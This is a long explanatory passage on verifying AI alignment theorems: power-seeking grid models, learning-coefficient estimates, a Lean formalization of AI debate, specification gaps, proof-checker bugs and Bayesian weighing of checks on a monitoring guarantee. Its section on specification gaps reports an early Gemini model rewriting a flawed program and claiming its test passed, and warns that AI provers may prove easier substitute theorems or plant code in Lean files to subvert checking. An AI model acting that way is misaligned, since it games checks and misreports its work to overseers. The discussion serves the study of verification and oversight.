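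Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris calculated this measure for agents that can move to a neighbouring grid cell or stay put at each step. Harris drew each cell's reward at random between 0 and 1, used a standard algorithm to find the best policy, and repeated this for many sets of rewards. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a maze, an agent with a γ of 0.01 had most POWER at junctions and least at dead ends. With a γ of 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, which are fairly close to every other cell.

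A reader can check the short-sighted case by hand. When γ is close to zero, only the next step matters, so POWER is the average of the best reward within one move. The best of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. A corner of the small grid offers three choices, including staying put, so its POWER is about 0.75. POWER is about 0.80 in the middle of a side and 0.83 in the centre. In the maze, it is about 0.67 at dead ends, 0.75 in corridors and 0.80 at three-way junctions. Harris found the same order, but it follows from the definition of POWER, so the agreement is evidence that the program is correct, not that AI systems will seek power.

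The calculations with two agents are more informative. Harris first found the best policy for a "human" agent alone on the grid, then froze that policy and found the best response for an "AI" agent. Each agent can be in any of nine cells, so the pair has 81 joint positions. When the two agents always had the same rewards, they had the same POWER in every position. When their rewards were unrelated, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, where the AI had the fewest options. Harris concluded that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete by default, at least in the settings he tried, and called this "direct experimental evidence" for instrumental convergence.

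Harris's grid model soundly establishes that unrelated goals can lead to conflict, but how often this happens elsewhere depends on Harris's modelling choices. Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents were, so whenever the AI moved to suit itself, it changed what the human received. If each had cared only about its own cell, the AI's position would have made no difference to the human, because the agents could share a cell. When Harris forbade sharing in a later part of the series, the interests of short-sighted agents moved closer together and those of far-sighted agents moved further apart. Since one rule had opposite effects even on a small grid, we shouldn't extrapolate from the grid to an economy.

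These agents were also all optimal and had complete information, whereas trained systems are neither optimal nor fully informed. No calculation can show that the definition captures what people mean by power. One commenter pointed out that babies would have more power than adults under this definition, since every decision in a finite life closes off others. Harris agreed with the reasoning and suggested an experiment to test it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* addresses the wider question of what such theorems imply about the danger from real AI systems.

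### The local learning coefficient

The other example compares a numerical estimate with an exact formula. A neural network usually has many parameter settings that work almost equally well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of good settings near a chosen one shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. If the loss (the network's error) may exceed its minimum by at most ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For a single parameter w with loss w², the good settings lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie within the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. Researchers track λ during training because changes in it have coincided with changes in how a network behaves.

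We can't compute exact values for most networks, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes an estimate. A program starts at the chosen setting and takes a long random walk that drifts towards lower loss, with a pull back to the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk, multiplied by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. In the smallest test, the formula gives the correct values, exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, if the walk visits each setting as often as the theory requires and we ignore the pull.

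To test the method on larger models, Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, with between 2 and 40 layers. They reported about 100 runs in each of the four smallest classes, 93 with around 10 million parameters and 54 in the largest class. The estimates closely followed the formula across the range of sizes, including when the walk began from a setting that ordinary training had found.

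The agreement supports both the method and the formula, because an error in either would probably have spoiled it. But Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best settings, whereas the program estimates the coefficient at one of them, so the two numbers can differ even when both are correct. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² × w₂⁴, for example, every point where either parameter is zero is a best setting. Near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 the loss behaves like w₂⁴, so λ is 1/4. Near w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 it behaves like w₁², so λ is 1/2. The smallest value, 1/4, is wrong for the second point. Lau and colleagues acknowledged this difference and expected it to be small in deep linear networks, but did not know whether it was.

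Some walks became unstable and "blew up", and the number of reported runs reflects these failures as well as the available computing power. If the method fails more often on awkward networks, the surviving runs make it look more accurate than it is. Lau and colleagues' advice on choosing the step size also comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, the same kind used in the test. Steps that are too small make the estimates too low, and steps that are too large can make them too high, so the choice matters a great deal when nobody knows the right answer.

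Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter test in *From Global to Local*. They used newer mathematics to calculate the exact coefficient at each chosen setting, and compared five versions of the random walk on 100 problems at a time. The original version was accurate at typical settings but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones, where the network has unusually many ways to change without getting worse. Two versions that adapt their step size did better on large networks at these degenerate settings but overestimated the coefficient at typical ones, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. The earlier comparison could not have separated these errors from real differences between settings.

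The stricter test has a limited range because, for typical settings, the exact calculation becomes infeasible beyond about 10,000 parameters. In larger networks, of up to 100 million parameters, only the most degenerate settings have been compared with exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried two versions on parts of a small language model, where there are no exact values, so they judged the versions by how stable the results were. There the original version could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without warning, while one of the adaptive versions failed obviously when its steps were too large.

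Success on deep linear networks also doesn't guarantee success on other networks. In a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best settings. In general it can be smaller. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, so the rule would give 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that deep linear networks therefore leave out some of the degeneracy that other networks may have.

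There is also no general proof that the random walk samples correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual theorems for such walks rely on assumptions that fail for every deep linear network with two or more layers. The assumptions can hold with one layer, but then there is no degeneracy to measure, so a checker who tested only that case would learn nothing about deeper networks. The calculations give good reason to use the method on networks like those tested, and to look for a theorem that explains why it works.

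## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A machine-checked proof covers every case, unlike a numerical test. But it proves only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem readers have in mind.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the usual choice for AI systems that do mathematics, the earlier claim about splitting a class into two teams looks like this:

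`theorem two_teams (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : ∃ m : Nat, n = m + m`

Here n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), h is the assumption that 4 divides n, and the conclusion is that n = m + m for some natural number m. To prove it, the author writes n as 4k and sets m = 2k. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's rules of logic.

Authors leave some steps of a proof to tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine arguments, and increasingly to language models. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the resulting proof. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel, the definitions and the final statement, and can skip the proof even if it runs to thousands of lines.

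A machine-checked proof can settle doubts that human readers can't. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for help with one of his own theorems because, after a year of obsessing over the proof, he still had "some small lingering doubts". According to a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

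### Doubly-efficient debate

The best example in alignment is a theorem about AI debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that predates prover-estimator debate. The earlier protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

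One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The person requesting the review gives instructions, such as to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. People will disagree about whether some studies have such a flaw, so each question like this has a probability that a person would answer yes. Following the instructions takes T steps, each of which produces one bit (0 or 1). Alice claims that the final bit is 1, meaning yes, with probability at least 2/3, while Bob claims that this probability is at most 1/3.

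The debate has one round for each step:

1. Alice gives the probability that the next bit is 1. If she thinks three quarters of people would call a study flawed, she gives 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and subtract 1 if the total is more than 1. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't bias the result.
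3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects many people's answers to that one question, and decides for Alice if the share of yes answers is close to her probability.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it.

The theorem also needs the procedure not to be too sensitive to people's opinions. If the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most δ, the probability of a final yes must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. Under this assumption, Theorem 6.2 of the paper has four parts:

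- If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5.
- The honest debater's computing time grows no faster than K² × T × log T.
- The judge needs a number of human answers that grows no faster than K², and computing time that grows no faster than K² + l × log T, where l is the length of a question.

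A 60% chance of the right verdict is not much, but holding 101 debates and taking the majority verdict raises it to about 98%.

The proof treats Alice's errors as differences of opinion. If each of her probabilities is within 1/d of the truth, the debate goes as it would in a population whose opinions differ from the real ones by less than 1/d. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so the probability of a final yes changes by less than 1/150, and a probability of 2/3 stays at least 0.66. The proof then allows a 1/50 chance that Alice estimates some probability badly and another 1/50 chance that the judge rules wrongly. This leaves 0.66 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.634, which is more than 3/5. For an honest Bob, the allowances add up to 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5.

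With these constants, the protocol needs a very large number of answers. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to a single question, or about 20 million if K is 1. The paper calls this number constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it does grow with K, which can be large. Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes. If each is certain to be yes, the plan always passes, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the plan passes only 37% of the time. K is then at least 632, and the judge needs about 8 trillion answers. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

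### What the Lean proof covers

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of Theorem 6.2 on the date that the paper bears. He called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper a baby step, and his main purpose was to learn the latest version of Lean. The project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists several differences from the paper, and the paper and Irving's code reveal others:

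| | Paper | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins | 3/5 and 2/5 | The same kind of guarantee, with different constants inside the protocol |
| Time | All computation | Only questions to the human judges |
| Memory | No bound in this theorem | Not covered |
| Random bits | The debaters produce them together | The protocol supplies them |
| When Bob may stop | After seeing the new bit | Before seeing it |
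| Sensitivity condition | Must hold for every input | Only the alternative opinions vary |

The sensitivity condition is easier to meet in the Lean version, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The other differences leave some of the paper's claims unchecked, including the bound on the judge's computing time and the claim that two debaters can produce a fair random bit. Anyone who relies on either has to check the paper's own argument. The argument for the random bit is short, but it requires copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, which a developer would have to ensure.

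The code that Irving posted and the paper differ in when Bob may stop the debate, which is easy to overlook. In the code, Bob sees Alice's probability and decides whether to accept it before the protocol draws the bit. In the paper, he decides afterwards, so a dishonest Bob could wait for a final bit that favours Alice and then stop the debate. This wouldn't help him much, because the judge would almost always uphold an honest Alice's probability. Neither published list of differences mentions this change in timing, although the paper's list gives only examples.

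The Lean proof makes slips in the printed proof much less worrying. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the judge's chance of error with an exponent of r/48d², where r is the number of answers, but the inequality they rely on gives only r/192d². The weaker exponent is still enough for their conclusion. They advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the formal version. The paper also passed peer review at ICML in 2024, and Eric Wieser, a Lean expert, reviewed the formal proof.

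None of this supports the interpretation. The theorem models human judgement as a source of independent answers with fixed probabilities, and assumes that the debaters can predict those probabilities very accurately. It covers only procedures in which a person could in principle have checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list all three as limits or open problems. They also ask what happens if people give wrong answers to some questions, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't cover the obfuscated arguments problem, which *How to Avoid Debate* names as a focus of recent work on the limits of debate.

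The requirement of a fixed procedure also excludes many practical questions. An engineer who wants to know whether a submarine will leak can simulate its hull in finer and finer detail, but there may be no level of detail that everyone accepts as final. Two debaters would have to agree where to stop before Theorem 6.2 could apply.

### A formalization of only the part its author needed

*Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) formalizes a result by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues about predictions that are as good as the truth for certain purposes. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain each day, and critics have a list of tests for telling real weather from weather drawn at random from the forecasts. The forecasts are ε-indistinguishable from reality if no test on the list separates the two by more than ε. Irving proves that a small circuit of simple operations can make such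 forecasts. Its size is at most proportional to |Y| × log|Y| / ε², where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, an ε of 0.01 and a constant of proportionality of 1, the bound is about 14,000 operations.

The original paper also examines how much data the forecaster needs and how that amount depends on the number of tests. Irving left both out because his work on AI safety requires only that a small circuit exists. This was a reasonable choice, and he stated it clearly. But someone who heard only that "outcome indistinguishability is formalized in Lean" might cite the Lean proof for a claim about training data, which it does not cover.

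### How to read a formalization

The reader should first compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper clause by clause, as in the table above, including the assumptions, the constants and the order in which things happen. An author's list of differences is a good start, but it may be incomplete, as Bob's timing shows.

The second job is to read every definition the statement uses, either directly or through other definitions. This is manageable in the debate project. Four files define probability distributions, computations, the human judges and the protocol, a fifth states the main theorems, and a sixth counts the questions each player asks. The remaining file contains proof details, which the reader can skip. The project defines a probability distribution, for example, as a finite list of outcomes with nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1. This is the usual definition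 restricted to finitely many outcomes, and the restriction is harmless here because every message in the formal debate is a single bit or comes from a finite sample.

Next, the reader should look for gaps that Lean permits. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. They can also add axioms, claims that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom would make anything provable. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any "sorry" shows up in that list. One of Lean's standard axioms, the axiom of choice, is harmless for most purposes, but it allows a proof that a strategy exists without giving any way to compute it, which someone who wants to run the strategy would need.

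Reports of formal proofs often mention only whether the files contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results that its Astra model had produced. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was verified. But the absence of "sorry" doesn't rule out added axioms or show that a formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped with the formalization and takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

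Finally, the reader should find at least one realistic case that meets the assumptions. The paper's sensitivity condition, for example, requires the change in the final probability to be strictly less than K times the change in people's opinions, for any *other* set of opinions. If someone formalizing this left out the word "other", the condition would also have to hold when the opinions don't change. Both sides would then be zero, and zero is not less than zero, so no procedure could meet the condition. Lean would still accept a valid proof of the theorem, but the theorem would not apply to any procedure.

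The paper's actual wording passes this test. A procedure that asks one question and reports the answer meets the condition with K = 2, because the final probability changes by exactly as much as the opinion does. A good formalization includes such an example and a proof that it satisfies every assumption. If the theorem is meant as a guarantee, the example should also resemble the system people want to use.

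### Specification gaps

A specification gap is a difference between a formal statement and what its author or reader meant. The formal claim about the two teams would have such a gap if n and m were rational numbers (fractions) instead of natural numbers. Lean would then accept a proof that any class can split into two equal teams, because a class of seven could make two teams of 3.5. The proof would contain no mistake and wouldn't need the assumption about divisibility.

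Some gaps come from Lean's own conventions. To avoid undefined expressions, its mathematical library defines any number divided by zero, and the logarithm of zero, as zero. This is usually harmless. But the KL divergence should be infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that happens. If someone writes out the sum in Lean using ordinary real numbers, the term for that outcome is zero, so the forecast incurs no penalty for it. This matters for theorems about natural latents because very small probabilities caused the resampling theorem to fail.

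A language model that struggles to prove a difficult theorem may instead prove an easier one with the same name. An early version of Gemini made a similar substitution when researchers gave it a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked for a test that would exercise the program. The model rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that the test passed. The risk is greater if developers train the model to get proofs accepted, because any shortcut the checker allows will then earn a reward.

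Before anyone starts a proof, people may also ask for something other than what they want, and someone else may then write their request incorrectly in Lean. For an alignment theorem, the first problem is the old one of interpreting what people want from what they ask for. Formalization helps a little because it forces authors to state every assumption, but no program can check whether a formal definition of "aligned" matches what people mean by the word.

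As a precaution, one Lean user writes the main statements with as little help from AI as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental and not introduced by an AI system to make the proof easier. The user also checks AI-written files for code that changes how Lean interprets a statement. In Lean's public benchmark for AI provers, people likewise write the trusted statements in separate files, and a program called a comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly those statements.

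### Faults in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets someone prove a falsehood and therefore any theorem, since anything follows from a falsehood. In 2026 the public bug list for Agda, another proof assistant, had 74 closed reports of proofs of falsehoods and 9 still open.

For this reason, several people have written independent kernels for Lean. An error would go undetected only if all of them missed it, and a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug in at least one. The Kernel Arena, a public comparison run by Lean's community, tested 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs in a round that was under way in November 2026. The official kernel rejected all 97. Nine of the others accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. Rechecking a proof with a second kernel adds little time, since the official kernel took about 34 minutes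 to recheck Lean's whole mathematical library and the fastest independent one took about a minute.

The invalid proofs work like the planted false claims used to test a numerical search. A kernel that rejects them avoids known mistakes but may have others. Still, a kernel bug is unlikely to explain a wrong alignment theorem if a person wrote the proof in good faith, because the author would have had to trigger the bug by accident.

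A proof needs extra checking when it comes from an AI system with an incentive to cheat. Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file, so a malicious file could interfere with the check. Some critics conclude that proof assistants are not robust against deliberate attack. Lean users have replied that the kernel has no known holes, and that the surrounding weaknesses exist because the developers have had other priorities. They think Lean would be easier to make robust than almost any other system for judging AI output. Both sides can be right. Until the weaknesses are fixed, the remedy is to run an independent kernel on the finished proof in a separate environment.

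### How cheap formalization has become

Formalization used to take so long that few people would do it for a theorem with a handful of readers, but that has changed quickly. Lean's developers describe a project in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of a programming language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line result took 27 working days with help from Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, and one difficult part took him two days.

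Public leaderboards show the same trend. The benchmark with the comparator consists of hard theorems, most of which already have published proofs in ordinary mathematical language. On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first on Lean's leaderboard with 45 problems solved. On a later version, Axiom Prover led with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians had solved only recently. The two totals are not strictly comparable because the organisers add problems over time. The ranking is also less informative than it seems, because the organisers dropped many problems that one system, Aristotle, could solve in a single attempt.

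Formalizing an alignment theorem is like solving these problems in that there is already an informal proof to follow, but it differs in who writes the formal statement. According to Lean's introduction to the benchmark, the organisers choose problems that need at most about a page of new definitions. ProofBench, another test of AI provers that Epoch AI tracks, also supplies a formal statement that experts have vetted. For an alignment theorem, somebody who understands the theory has to write the statement, and this may be most of the work if the theory has its own vocabulary.

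A failed attempt to formalize a proof is also informative. If a capable prover with a correct formal statement and a detailed informal proof gets stuck at one step, that step is a good place for a human checker to begin. Getting stuck doesn't refute the theorem, because the difficulty may come from a missing lemma in the library or an awkward definition.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. No group of referees could read that much quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main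 results. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

Within two days, experts had found a significant error that led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, and OpenAI later corrected others whose mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs, which were the majority.

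The three withdrawals give only a lower limit on the number of errors, since two days is too short to read 722 manuscripts. A researcher could learn more by comparing manuscripts with and without Lean proofs after a year. An error in a manuscript with a complete Lean proof would almost certainly lie in the formal statement, the definitions or a part that nobody had formalized. Counting such errors would give the best available measure of how common specification gaps are.

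The Lean proofs also did not help readers understand the results. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI garbage, and that another mathematician could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A reader in that position can know that a formal statement is true but be unable to judge whether it is the statement they care about. If AI systems start to produce alignment theorems at this rate, people will have to spend their time checking the statements.

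Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI will add more Lean proofs as they become available. Until then, a reader who wants to use a result should check whether it has a Lean proof, because a figure for the whole collection is little evidence about any single manuscript.

### Theories that still lack a machine-checked proof

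No one appears to have published a formalization of infra-Bayesianism, natural latents or logical induction (a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them). Someone may have a private one, but outsiders can't rely on it.

A proof assistant would have caught the error in the resampling theorem without a numerical search. In Lean, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to prove that their distributions were close enough for the approximation they used, and they would have been unable to do so.

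Lorell's replacement theorem is a good candidate for formalization because its proof is short and its definitions would fit on about a page, which is roughly the limit for problems on Lean's benchmark. The main risk is in the treatment of zero probabilities, so a reader should check that first.

The infra-Bayesian posts of 2020 would take much more work to formalize. A formalizer would have to define sa-measures, infradistributions and infrakernels before stating the main results, and only someone who knows the theory well could confirm that the definitions were right. An AI prover might then fill in the proofs. Kosoy and Appel could make this easier by writing, or at least approving, the formal definitions themselves.

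## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem may have a starting estimate of how often such theorems are false, a numerical test that found no violation, and an outsider's new proof. They have to combine these into a single probability that the theorem is true, then allow for the chance that it is true but doesn't apply to the system they care about.

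### Allowing for a flawed argument

Experts who calculate the probability of an event do so on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The probability of X is its probability if the argument is sound times the chance that the argument is sound, plus its probability if the argument is unsound times the chance that the argument is unsound. Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of a catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the second term is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it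 comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

A theorem with a sound proof is true, so for a proof P(X | A) is 1. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that any remaining doubt about a proven theorem is doubt about whether somebody made a mistake.

The starting estimates from the section on published errors fit this formula. Out of 100 alignment theorems that no outsider has checked, about 33 have a serious error. About 15 of those are false, and the other 18 are true despite a broken proof. A theorem with a broken proof therefore has about a 55% chance of being true, and the formula gives an unchecked theorem a 1 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.33, or about 85%, chance of being true.

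### What a broken proof shows

A reader who learns that a proof is broken should therefore lower their confidence in the theorem only from 85% to about 55%, because any other reasons to believe the theorem still hold.

The same essay illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model turns out to have a bug and there is no other information, the reader should go back to about 50%, because the bug is not evidence for the challenger.

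Ord and colleagues describe how Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, when the collider had already been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The flaw did not show that the collider was dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, and their limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original one.

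A counterexample shows that a theorem is false. If Gillen and Harwood had found only the flaw in the proof of the resampling theorem, and no counterexample, the theorem might still have been true. The claim about deterministic latents that depended on the theorem might still be true, since it has lost its proof but nobody has refuted it.

Sometimes a result has other support that is just as good. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* mentions that Isaac Newton solved a probability problem in two ways. His abstract argument was completely wrong, and readers didn't notice for more than 250 years, but he had also got the answer by correctly listing the cases.

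### Updating on two checks

Suppose there is a theorem that a monitoring system will miss at most one in a million harmful actions as long as certain assumptions hold. All the figures for this theorem are illustrative. The reader starts with an 80% chance that the theorem is true, a little below the 85% above because the proof is long.

The theorem then passes a numerical test. A true theorem would pass 98% of the time, since a bug or rounding error occasionally makes one seem to fail. A false theorem would pass 40% of the time. Next, an outsider proves the theorem independently. The outsider would manage this for 95% of true theorems and would produce a convincing but mistaken proof for 15% of false ones.

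It is easiest to follow the calculation by imagining 1,000 theorems like this one:

| Stage | True theorems remaining | False theorems remaining | Chance that a remaining theorem is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After passing the numerical test | 784 | 80 | 91% |
| After an outside re-proof | 745 | 12 | 98% |

A quicker method uses odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the theorem is true divided by its probability if the theorem is false. For the numerical test this is 0.98/0.40, or 2.45, and for the re-proof it is 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3. The starting odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2.45 gives 9.8 to 1, a probability of 91%, and multiplying that by 6.3 gives about 62 to 1, or 98%.

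A failed test changes the estimate much more than a passed one. Of the 1,000 theorems, 16 true ones and 120 false ones would fail, so a theorem that fails has a 12% chance of being true. If exact arithmetic confirms the violation, that chance falls to practically zero.

### From a true theorem to a real system

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the theorem's assumptions hold for the monitoring system a developer has built. Before the checks, the chance that the theorem is true and applies to that system was 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. After the checks, it is 0.98 × 0.30, or 29.4%. Certainty that the theorem is true would raise this only to 30%, so further proof-checking can add at most 0.6 percentage points.

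Ord and colleagues give a reason for multiplying these two numbers. They divide a scientific argument into a background theory, a model of the particular case and a calculation, and they treat the calculation's correctness as independent of the other two. Similarly, whether a theorem follows from its assumptions doesn't depend on whether a particular system satisfies them. But if the outsider had to add an assumption to make the proof work, the reader would need to re-estimate the 30%, because the system would have one more condition to meet.

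A model can fail even when the theory behind it is good. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the extra energy, so checking their arithmetic would not have caught the error.

Branwen's essay quotes Richard Hamming's account of a similar problem. During the development of the atomic bomb, a colleague asked Hamming to check a calculation, which turned out to be the probability that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him the arithmetic seemed correct, but he didn't know about the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at the necessary energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted him to check the arithmetic, not the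 physics.

The developer can now use the full formula to estimate how often the monitor will miss a harmful action. Suppose it would miss 10% of them if the guarantee is false or doesn't apply. The estimate is then 0.24 × 0.000001 + 0.76 × 0.10, or 7.6%, before the checks and 7.0% after them. The theorem's "one in a million" has almost no effect on either figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the general rule that someone who is 99% sure of an argument can't use it to lower their estimate of an event's probability by more than a factor of 100. By the same rule, someone who is 30% sure can't lower their estimate by half.

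Checking the assumptions would change the estimate much more than the re-proof would. Suppose the developer tests whether the monitor satisfies them, using a test that the monitor would pass 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 3, less than half that of the re-proof, but it would raise the chance that the assumptions hold from 30% to 56%, and the chance that the guarantee is true and applies from just under 30% to 55%. A failure would reduce the chance that the guarantee is true and applies to about 6%, so the developer would know not to rely on the theorem.

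### Checks that share a weakness

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that passing one check doesn't make a false theorem more likely to pass another. A simple mistake is to count the same check several times. If someone runs the numerical test three times with the same code over the same range of cases, and multiplies by 2.45 each time, their estimate of the chance that the theorem is true rises from 80% to 98%. It should rise only to 91%, as it would after one run, because a false theorem that passed the first time will almost certainly pass again.

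Separate proofs can also share a mistake. In 1933, Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem about extending a number system while prescribing how the extension behaves at a finite list of primes. George Whaples published a simpler proof in 1942. In 1948, a student presented Whaples's proof at a seminar in Princeton, and none of the students noticed anything wrong. *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*, a history of this part of algebra, quotes a letter from one of them, John Tate. He recalls that a few days after the presentation, another participant, Shianghao Wang, brought the professor a counterexample to a lemma in the proof, and an hour or two later had a counterexample to the theorem itself.

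Grunwald had taken a lemma from his own thesis without seeing that the prime 2 needs special treatment, and Whaples missed the exception too. Wang's counterexample uses the number 16, which is not the eighth power of any whole number. Yet for any odd prime, some eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16 when divided by that prime. For example, 3⁸ is 6,561, and both 6,561 and 16 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The difference appears when dividing by 32, a power of 2, because every eighth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, whereas 16 leaves 16. A numerical test that used only odd primes would have missed the exception.

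A reader in 1947 who started out 80% sure of the theorem and treated the two proofs as independent re-proofs, each with a likelihood ratio of 6.3, would have ended up more than 99% sure of it, even though it is false. But the theorem fails only in rare cases, and the main result that depended on it needed only a weaker version, which is true.

Independent arguments are more useful when they would fail for different reasons. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) calculate that if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain one. They suggest that mathematicians can still be confident of long proofs because many distinct arguments lead to the same claims. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) gives a Bayesian justification for believing a claim more strongly when several distinct lines of reasoning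 support it.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider rests on three lines of argument, a feature that Ord and colleagues praise. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then the harmlessness of black holes made by cosmic rays would be good evidence that the collider's were harmless too. If both arguments fail, the survival of dense old stars is still evidence of safety, because dangerous black holes would have destroyed them long ago. A mistake about evaporation would leave this last argument intact. Ord and colleagues still did not think this settled the matter, given the stakes.

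The checks on the monitoring theorem may overlap more than these. A false theorem that passes a numerical test probably fails only in unusual cases, and an outsider trying to prove it might overlook the same cases. The outsider would mistakenly "prove" 30 of the 200 false theorems. If the checks are independent, 12 of these 30 also pass the numerical test, and the chance that the theorem is true is 98%. At worst, all 30 pass and the chance falls to 96%.

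The evidence weakens more if the outsider is not really independent. Suppose the outsider learned the subject from the authors, borrowed their main lemmas, and would therefore accept 60% of false theorems instead of 15%. The re-proof then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and raises the chance that the theorem is true from 91% to 94%.

The resampling theorem had a less obvious version of this problem. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the proof and the decision to dismiss violations as rounding error both depended on the belief that nothing important happens at tiny probabilities. Anyone with two favourable checks should therefore ask what single mistake would let a false theorem pass both.

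### A test that false theorems usually pass

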